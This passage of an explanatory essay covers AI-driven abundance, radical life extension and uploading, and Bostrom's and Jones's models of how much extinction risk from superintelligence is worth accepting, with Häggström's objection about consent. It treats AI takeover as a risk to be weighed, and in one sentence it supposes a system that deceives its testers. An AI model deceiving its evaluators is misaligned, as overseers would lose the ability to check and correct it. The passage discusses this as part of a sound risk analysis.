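
On the podcast where Musk announced his epic income, the host, Tim Pool, asked where the average person would get the money to buy from him. Musk answered that people could rent robots. He said a contractor might manage twenty of them and earn twenty times as much, and would need no capital as long as the work brought in more than the lease cost. Gioino notes that Musk didn't say what would happen to the contractors and drivers the robots replace.

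Competition would also keep the contractor's income from staying twenty times higher. If one contractor can rent twenty robots, so can all the others. They would offer far more building work and undercut one another until the price was not much above the cost of the lease. Customers would benefit from cheap building, and the robots' owners would collect the rent. Musk's example is therefore better evidence for falling prices than for high incomes.

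Workers have also had power because employers needed their labor and governments needed their taxes. They could strike or leave for a better employer. People who live on a dividend have none of that leverage if the government or the owners decide to pay less. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap.

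Some advocates of AI think history supports the hope of abundance. At the UN, Altman called for a new Renaissance of creativity rather than a new Industrial Revolution of upheaval. Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, replied that the Industrial Revolution was the better model. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, whereas industrial growth eventually transformed ordinary people's lives. Around 1800, about one English child in three died before the age of five, compared with about one in 200 today. Koopman, who runs the pro-technology Abundance Institute, fears that the regulation Altman wants would entrench the largest AI companies and leave everyone else dependent on their patronage.

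Industrialisation spread its benefits widely but slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, helped by factories' continuing need for workers, unions and wider voting rights. If machines can do nearly all the work, demand for labour may not help spread the gains again. Voters could still spread them through taxation, which would require a smaller sacrifice from owners in a vastly richer economy. Altman's fund and OpenAI's proposals rely on this possibility, which is most plausible if citizens secure their share while employers still need them.

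### Energy and human company

The science writer Adam Becker thinks the dream of abundance ignores physics. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticises the vision of a future with limitless energy, time and resources, as Farrell (2025) explains in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Becker argues that accepting physical limits would force people to face political problems that supporters of this vision prefer to ignore.

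Simple arithmetic supports his point about the "forever" in his title. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would exceed all that sunlight in about 35 years. But after ten years of such growth it would still be less than 0.2% of the sunlight, even if machines became no more efficient. Physical limits rule out endless growth, but they would still allow everyone to live comfortably.

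Practical limits arrive much sooner. Altman says the main physical bottlenecks for abundant intelligence are chips and electricity. He has also written that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is well within grasp. As Gioino recalls, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission used the same phrase in 1954 to describe the electricity that the next generation would enjoy. The power stations turned out to be expensive, even though uranium was cheap.

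Other things stay scarce because people want them from a person. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform today as it did in Mozart's time, so live music becomes expensive relative to machine-made goods. The economist William Baumol used this example in the 1960s to explain why the cost of services tends to rise. AI could break the pattern wherever people care only about the result, such as a correct diagnosis, but it would help less when a dying patient wants another person in the room.

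Altman sees people's preference for other people over machines as a source of future jobs. He writes that we are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. He adds that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, although the people who do them find them satisfying. Human company could give people who don't own machines something to sell. But they would still need customers with money, and those customers might all choose the same few people, such as popular singers.

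### What people would do all day

In 2024 Musk put the chance of a good outcome, with no jobs and no shortages, at about 80%. Fortune (2024) reported him saying the remaining question would be whether life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than people. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the fullest philosophical treatment of that question. Bostrom assumes a "solved world", in which technology is close to its limits and people govern themselves well, and asks what would be left for them to do.

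Losing paid work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, is the easier problem. He thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy conversation, art, sport and nature could cope with it. The harder problem is deep redundancy, the loss of reasons for effort in general, because people would know of a shortcut to whatever they tried hard to achieve. Someone who goes to the gym to stay healthy could take a pill instead. Someone who studies to understand physics might have the knowledge put straight into their brain, and a parent might suspect that a robot would bring up the child better.

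Bostrom gives five answers. Life could contain far more pleasure than it does now, a benefit he thinks intellectuals dismiss too quickly. Experience could also be richer, with pleasure attached to beauty or understanding instead of to nothing in particular. People could do things purely for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use a club to get the ball into the hole, though carrying it would be easier. They would also keep some purposes that come from ties to other people and to traditions. For example, a friend who wants to hear from you wants a letter you wrote, even if a machine could write a better one.

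Artificial purposes have a weakness, because someone who invents a goal can abandon it as soon as it becomes difficult. Bostrom suggests that people could bind themselves to a goal, or use technology to make themselves want it. Commitments to other people are a stronger answer, since a promise still holds when the person who made it gets bored. Neither answer restores the purpose a surgeon has in saving lives that nobody else could save, but few people would keep cancer in the world to preserve that purpose.

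Evidence about life without the need to work is mixed. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had more time to read. But they were also poor and had not chosen to stop working. Swedish economists who followed lottery winners found that people with large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives a decade later, and that most winners cut back their work only a little. These winners had money and could choose whether to work, but they also lived among people who still had jobs.

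## The hope of escaping death

Many enthusiasts also hope that AI will put off death. They mean several different things by this, some of which would require far more of AI than others.

| Form of the hope | What would happen | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for particular diseases | Doctors remove one cause of death at a time | Help design drugs, as it already does |
| Slowed or reversed ageing | The body declines more slowly or grows younger | Find out why cells and organs decline, and how to reset them safely |
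| Longevity escape velocity | Life expectancy rises by more than a year each year | Keep producing new treatments before the old ones stop being enough |
| Cryonics | A company stores a dead person at a very low temperature | Work out how to repair both the fatal illness and the damage from storage |
| Mind uploading | A computer runs a person's mind | Map a brain in enough detail and simulate it |
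| Digital re-creation | A program imitates someone who has died | Learn from letters and recordings, as chatbots already can |

Curing diseases one at a time would lengthen life less than most people expect. In 1990 the demographer Jay Olshansky and his colleagues calculated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because many of the people saved would soon die of something else. An adult's overall risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Radical life extension, meaning medicine that adds decades or centuries to life, would therefore have to treat ageing itself.

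### Ageless people would still die

Someone who never aged could still die of other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how long such a person might live. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If the annual risk stayed at 0.07% for life, life expectancy would be 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. A rate of 0.05% would give 2,000 years, and 0.08% would give 1,250.

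If people did not age and their risk of death was 0.07% a year, half would be dead after about 990 years, and only about one in 1,100 would reach the age of 10,000. The risk would not rise with age, so someone who had already lived 900 years could expect another 1,400 on average. Bostrom, who uses the figure to calculate how much risk from AI would be worth accepting, considers it conservative. Superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections, and an uploaded mind with backup copies could last much longer.

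### Kurzweil's dates

At longevity escape velocity, a 70-year-old who could expect to live 15 more years could still expect at least 15 more at 71, and at 80. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea in the 2000s, pointed out that reaching it wouldn't require a complete cure for ageing at the start, because a treatment that added twenty years to people's lives would give researchers that long to find the next one.

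An adult's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age, doubling about every eight years. To keep that risk from rising as a group of 70-year-olds gets older, the death rate at every age would have to fall by about 8% every year. In rich countries, it has usually fallen by 1% or 2% a year.

Ray Kurzweil expects AI to close that gap. According to *A futurist predicts that humanity will be able to stop aging* (2025), he told the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners that people would gain more than a year for every year they lived after 2029. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes him giving a range of 2029 to 2035, and Ynetnews reports that his latest date is around 2032. He moved the date before 2029 arrived, so he has never had to admit missing it. He also promises less than people often say he does. "I don't guarantee immortality," he told Jefferson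 Public Radio (2025), and when the host of Science Friday recalled him imagining that people might live forever, he replied that this wasn't exactly what he was saying.

Kurzweil argues that biology is becoming a branch of computing. AI can screen millions of molecules and simulate processes that researchers used to study slowly in the laboratory, so medicine should speed up as computers did. Kurzweil, who is 78, also offers his own health as evidence. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, he says that an external artificial pancreas manages his diabetes and that new drugs have lowered his cholesterol so far that he no longer worries about heart disease. Those treatments may well add years to his life, but they control two diseases and do not treat ageing itself.

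Critics quoted by Ynetnews reply that most of the twentieth century's gains came from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and fewer deaths in infancy, and that progress has since slowed in the longest-lived countries. Saving a baby from diphtheria can add eighty years of life, whereas saving a 90-year-old from pneumonia adds only a few. By the end of 2026 no trial had shown that a drug makes people age more slowly. Kurzweil can be right only if death rates in old age start falling at least four times as fast within about six years. That is a fair test of the forecast, although even such a fall by 2032 would not prove that later treatments would arrive in time.

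Kurzweil has a personal reason to want this. His father Fredric, a conductor who had fled Vienna in 1938, died of heart disease in 1970, when Ray was 22. Kurzweil kept his father's letters, music and other papers, and in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) he talks about using them and AI to bring his father back. He later helped his daughter, the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil, make a chatbot that answers questions with sentences Fredric wrote, a project she describes in *Artificial: A Love Story* (2023).

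A better chatbot could write new sentences in Fredric's style, but it would have to invent anything he never wrote down. It might comfort a son who misses his father's turns of phrase, but it wouldn't help Fredric himself.

### Research on ageing in 2026

Scientists can already return old skin cells to their original state in the laboratory, and the next step is to do it inside a living body, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize for finding four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A cell that reverts completely loses its identity and may grow into a tumour, so Life Biosciences, a Boston company, uses only three of the genes, without the one most closely linked to cancer, and switches them on for a limited time. It hopes an old nerve cell will then work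 like a young one but remain a nerve cell.

The company is testing this therapy, called ER-100, on people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the nerve between the eye and the brain. A doctor injects a virus carrying the genes into one eye, and the patient takes a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to keep the genes active. In October 2026 researchers reported that the treatment appeared safe in the first three patients and that two showed early signs of better vision (Park, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, 2026). DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) adds that these results came from day 56, at the lowest dose, in a trial planned for up to 18 people. 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) reports that an independent safety committee has since allowed three times that dose for the next group. Results from three patients can't show that the therapy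 works, because scores on visual field tests vary from day to day and often improve with practice.

Even if the eye treatment succeeded completely, the rest of the body would be as old as before. Life Biosciences says it is treating one age-related disease at a time and regards rejuvenating the whole body as a distant goal. The eye is a convenient place to start because doctors can watch it closely and the drug is unlikely to spread beyond it. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing at the University of Washington, sees enormous potential in the technique but also a high chance of catastrophic side effects at this early stage, according to 医学界's *全球首针“返老还童针”打入人体，什么来头？* (2026).

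ER-100 came from years of conventional laboratory work, but AI has since begun to contribute to the same field. In August 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which Altman had invested $180 million, announced that they had used a specialised language model to redesign two of Yamanaka's proteins. The new versions raised some markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold in human cells in a dish.

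Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's AI-designed lung drug, is also claimed to rejuvenate patients. Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, describes how researchers went back to blood samples from 42 of the 71 people in the drug's trial and measured nearly 3,000 proteins. They fed the results into six "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate a person's biological age. All six gave younger readings for patients on the drug. After four weeks on one of the doses, the clocks built to estimate age in years showed a drop of 2.7 to 3.5 years, but the trend then levelled off.

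Every patient had a serious lung disease, so the clocks may have detected healthier lungs instead of slower ageing. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* points out that nobody knows in advance whether a given clock will overstate or understate a treatment's effect. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told The Next Web that three extra years for everyone would add up to more lifetimes than humanity has lost in all its wars. Three years for eight billion people is indeed about 340 million lifetimes of 70 years. But nobody in the trial is known to have gained three years of life, and a treatment can make a patient appear younger without slowing ageing.

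### Waiting in the cold

People who expect to die before such treatments arrive can sign up for cryonics. After a customer's legal death, a company cools the body, or only the head, and keeps it in liquid nitrogen in the hope that better medicine will make revival possible. As long as the company stays in business, it makes little difference to the customer whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130.

Researchers in Minnesota reported in 2023 that they had stored rat kidneys at about −150 °C for up to 100 days, warmed them and transplanted them successfully. But nobody has revived a whole mammal from such storage, and a brain has to keep its memories as well as its living cells. If storage destroys the structures that hold those memories, no amount of intelligence will recover them.

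Another method fixes the brain with chemicals before cooling it. This preserves the connections between neurons better but rules out reviving the tissue. By 2018 Altman had paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that planned to offer the procedure. Its customers could return only if someone scanned their brains and simulated them on a computer.

### Would the copy be you?

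*Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) collects arguments for and against uploading. Broderick recalls a simulation in which a Japanese supercomputer took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of activity in about 1% of a human brain. Simulating the whole brain in real time would therefore take roughly 240,000 times the computing power, which he thought might be available in about 30 years. Mapping the brain may prove harder. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram, made with the help of AI, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain.

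Broderick holds that the mind is nothing more than the workings of the brain and body, so a machine could in principle reproduce it. Even if he is right and the upload is conscious, it could still be a different person from the one who was uploaded.

Imagine that a woman called Ana has her brain scanned and wakes up in the clinic. A second Ana, on a screen, remembers arriving that morning and is delighted that the procedure worked. A doctor then tells the woman in the bed that she has a week to live. The copy's survival is unlikely to console her. They can't both be Ana, because they are two people and only one of them is dying. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the copy would have been exactly the same, and it's hard to see why killing the woman in the bed would turn the copy into her. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point in the 1950s about a man who wakes up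 with the memories of Guy Fawkes. The man's brother could wake up with them too, and they couldn't both be Guy Fawkes.

Replacing a brain gradually looks safer than copying it all at once. Suppose surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, while she goes on with her daily life. Nobody seems to die, and there is only ever one Ana. The philosopher David Chalmers, a contributor to the book, is more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement than sudden copying. But small steps can add up to a large change, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The surgeons might also keep the old neurons and reassemble them in another body, and that woman would have Ana's original brain and a strong claim to be her.

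Defenders of uploading usually reply that a person is not a particular piece of matter. On the psychological-continuity view, which goes back to John Locke, Ana survives as long as her memories, intentions and character continue through a chain of overlapping links. Today she remembers yesterday, yesterday she remembered the day before, and an upload would continue the chain. Two copies are a problem for this view, because both continue her equally well. Derek Parfit accepted this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that what matters in survival is that someone will carry on one's memories and plans, not identity itself. He wrote that believing this made his own death seem less bad, though it may not persuade someone with a week to live.

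An upload's testimony wouldn't settle whether Ana had survived, because the copy would sincerely report that she had even if the original had died during the procedure. Nicholas Agar, in a chapter of the same book, argues that uploading is therefore a bad bet. Someone who could take rejuvenation medicine instead would get much of the benefit without the risk of being replaced by a stranger. This argument is much weaker for a dying person who has no other treatment.

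### Would a very long life be worth having?

Williams also wrote the best-known argument against living forever, "The Makropulos Case" (1973). It is named after a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and cold, refuses to take any more of the elixir, and dies.

Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her. He argued that people have reason to go on living because of "categorical" desires, such as the wish to bring up a child or finish a book, whereas hunger gives someone a reason to eat only if they are going to be alive anyway. Someone who lived forever with the same character would eventually exhaust these desires. If their character changed enough to supply new ones, the person enjoying the distant future would have little in common with the one who had hoped for it.

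According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), John Martin Fischer replies that people never tire of some pleasures if they space them well. Someone who has heard a favourite symphony fifty times may still look forward to hearing it next year. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds that boredom need not make a life worthless. A person running a successful malaria programme would have very good reasons to stay alive, even if it bored her. Desires also change in ordinary lives. A toddler cares about almost nothing that will matter to her at forty, yet she has good reason to grow up.

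People who use psychological continuity to defend uploading can also argue that a person could survive a thousand years of slow change, because the chain of psychological links could stay unbroken. But Parfit thought that direct connections, such as remembering an event, also matter, and few of these might remain after a thousand years.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's thesis, arguing that some unusual people might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This argument is strong against an elixir that makes death impossible but poor against a treatment that people can stop taking, as Elina did.

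*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) criticises the defence of death. In the story, a dragon representing ageing demands thousands of human lives every day, and because nobody can kill it, people learn to live with it. Officials run trains to its mountain, and a royal adviser on morality calls the shortness of life a blessing. Then a small boy says, "I want my granny back." The people build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late. Bostrom argues that accepting ageing made sense while nobody could do anything about it, but that stories praising acceptance now delay the search for a cure. He wants more years of health and sees no point in adding years of sickness.

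Bostrom's fable gives people a reason to distrust arguments that something unavoidable is good. It doesn't refute Williams's argument that endless life would be tedious, which would be just as strong if everyone could choose to live forever. Bostrom also makes the choice easier than it may be in reality, because killing the dragon harms almost nobody, while an end to ageing could keep a dictator in power for centuries.

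The fable is a plea for care as well as haste. A week before the planned launch, the scientists tell the king that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but he sends them back to check everything again, because a miss would mean waiting another four years. At the dragon's rate of 100,000 people a day, that delay would mean about 146 million deaths. The extra week was justified if it cut the chance of failure by about half a percentage point.

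## How much risk would a chance of a very long life justify?

In Bostrom's fable, if the missile had missed, the people could have tried again four years later, but a superintelligence that went wrong might kill everyone. Bostrom considers this risk in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", the 2026 working paper behind the figure of 1,400 years. He asks how high it could be and still leave people with a longer life expectancy than they have now, and how long they should wait for the risk to fall.

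### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The operation might kill them at once, but if it works they gain many healthy years. He prefers this to the comparison critics have made with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

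"Everyone" means something different in the two sentences. If nobody builds it, everyone now alive eventually dies, but their children and grandchildren carry on. Bostrom sets this difference aside by adopting a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters through its effects on particular people, here those now alive, and he leaves future generations for later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person now has about 40 years left. Success would raise that to 1,400, and failure would kill everybody at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

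(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be about 33%.

The general condition also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. In the version with only 60 years, the same improvement raises the limit from 33% to 67%.

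### If the long life is only a possibility

The 97% figure assumes that a successful launch is sure to bring the longer life, which research on ageing doesn't yet justify. If success had only a 5% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise left people with 40, the average would be 0.05 × 1,400 + 0.95 × 40 = 108 years, and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/108, or about 63%. With a 1% chance, the average would be 53.6 years and the limit about 25%. If success made life neither longer nor better, no risk would be worth taking.

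So the hope of escaping death accounts for the whole result, and even a small chance of escape can justify a large risk. That is partly a weakness of reasoning from averages. Suppose success offered one chance in 10,000 of living for a million years as an uploaded mind. The average lifespan would rise by 100 years and the limit on acceptable risk would be 71%, although almost nobody who took the gamble would live any longer.

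The model may also oversimplify failure. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of building one tolerable. But it might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which would count as a success if we measured only years of life.

### Choosing a date

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer, though some of them will die in the meantime. To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 20% would fall to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The number of years to wait is then

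*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, about 0.105 for progress of 10% a year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50% it comes to 2.68, whose logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. Bostrom works out many such cases, including these:

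| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting gains people almost nothing if safety hardly improves, and when it improves very fast, they don't need to wait long.

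If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still about 19%, slightly worse than the odds in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Another year of work would then remove just under two percentage points of risk, but in the model about the same share of people would die during that year.

### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Accelerationists often cite such figures as a reason to hurry, but whether a delay is worth these deaths depends on what the delay achieves.

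If the risk today is 20%, launching now gives each person an 80% chance of surviving into the new era. If the launch is delayed a year, each person has a 99.24% chance of living that long and must then survive the launch. The overall chances are equal when 0.9924 × (1 − *p*) = 0.80, which makes the new risk *p* about 19.4%. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A cut of that size saves 50 million people on average, the same number who would die during the year but would have survived an immediate launch. If the risk were already below 0.76%, even removing it completely wouldn't justify a year's wait.

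Bostrom's formula makes waiting look deadlier than this because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is more than three times the share of people who will actually die this year, because most deaths come in old age and much of the world is young. The difference matters most for short delays. If the risk starts at 20% and progress cuts it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months and a risk at launch of about 19%. With realistic death rates for the next decade, which rise to about 0.9% as people now alive grow older, the same formula gives a wait of roughly ten years and a risk of about 7%.

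### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a century from now count for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. The highest risk worth taking in an immediate launch falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

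If life after the launch is twice as good, however, impatience also becomes a reason to hurry, and the 44% limit rises to 72%. But even an infinitely good new life would not justify rushing every launch. With the same discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, launching at once would be best only if the risk were below 34%, because people must survive the launch to enjoy the new life, and waiting makes the launch safer.

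Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die on the spot, although the average outcome is the same as not playing. Bostrom allows for this by giving each extra year less value than the one before. He takes the worth of a life to be its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical value from research in health economics, so a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much. If the life expectancies are treated as definite lifespans, this lowers the limit in the simple model only from 97% to 93%. For the one-in-10,000 chance of a million years, the limit drops much further, from 71% to 15%. Nobody knows whether the same power holds for lives of many centuries, since the research concerned lives of ordinary length.

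### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose a launch carries a 20% risk. For a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying within the year, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the launch risk by more than 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year would need a cut of about four points.

Bostrom combines this with the prioritarian view in ethics, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Old or seriously ill people may not live to see a safer launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose, so giving them priority favours an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so giving them priority doesn't favour waiting.

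Bostrom also considers the opposite view, that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. This would favour the young and a later launch. He thinks people find the view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's lives for a chance to live longer.

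### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. In one of his scenarios, AGI is ready now and safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after the first stage and 10% after the second. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, the combined length of those two stages.

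If those months are so productive, it can make sense to reach them sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly, then be ready to pause before using it at full scale. He proposes that they decide how long to pause by testing the system, launching early if it keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing.

The advice depends on assumptions about the size and timing of the burst of progress. A system clever enough to deceive its testers might be harder to study than its weaker predecessors. Someone also has to delay deployment once the system is built. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that any such lead is only a few months.

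He sees more dangers in a government-imposed pause. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so progress would be explosive when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

A treatment for ageing developed without AGI would weaken the case for hurrying. In the scenario above with a starting risk of 50%, cutting the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400 before the launch would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. Anyone who expects the current trials of rejuvenation to produce one within a few decades has a reason to wait that his main figures don't include.

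### Money and years of life

Bostrom counts years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth.

In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Economists value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year, based on how much money Americans accept for taking small risks of death. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the first year of AI is worth the risk. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and their lives become worth more in money. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk is as bad as losing 10% of consumption, and people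 should stop using the AI.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a total risk of about 4%. If the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't start in either case, because the cost would be 12%.

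In a second model, people take a single risk of extinction at the start in return for faster growth and possibly longer lives. The table gives the highest risk that Jones finds worth taking. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
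|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7%, because the benefit of consumption has a limit. On the scale Jones uses, death scores 0 and an average American's life today scores 6. Each doubling of consumption adds half as much as the last, so no amount can lift the score above 7. If living standards would otherwise never improve, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. Since they would grow by 2% a year anyway, the extra benefit is smaller and the justified risk is half that.

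Longer life has no such ceiling in his model. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying, so a fall in mortality can directly offset a rise in extinction risk. With his discounting, halving the death rate alone would justify a 25% risk, and faster growth adds only a few percentage points. The hope of longer life therefore supports a much larger gamble than the hope of abundance alone, which supports a risk of a few per cent unless people value extra wealth unusually highly.

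Like Bostrom, however, Jones assumes that a successful launch would certainly bring the longer life. If the death rate had only a 5% chance of halving, the tolerable risk for γ = 2 and 10% growth would be about 6.5%, slightly above the 4.9% for growth alone. In Bostrom's simple model, the same 5% chance would make a risk of up to 63% tolerable, because the longer life is 1,400 years instead of 200 and he doesn't discount it.

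Other economic work supports more caution. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner would do about an AI that might take over the world's main decisions. A planner with realistic aversion to risk would spend a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might choose not to build the AI if some risk remained. They find that this result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit.

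A risk worth accepting when nothing more can reduce it may still be worth spending money to reduce when something can. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. Spending on safety also has an advantage over delay in Bostrom's terms, because it doesn't require anyone to die waiting for AGI.

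### Who agreed to the operation?

Surgeons get a patient's consent before operating. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that a ban also decides for other people, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. That is true, but medical ethics treats the two cases differently. A patient who will die without a dangerous operation may choose it for herself, but she may not insist that her neighbours have it too.

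Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and wouldn't agree even to 1%. He offers no survey, but people clearly care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but he expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their grandparents'. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive, and leaves out the wish that humanity should continue.

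Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it. He fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. Bostrom has replied to similar complaints that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth working out separately, just as he worked out in earlier papers what follows from counting future people. The restriction appears in his abstract and subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. But the line about surgery, which readers are most likely to remember, isn't worded as a conclusion from one ethical view.

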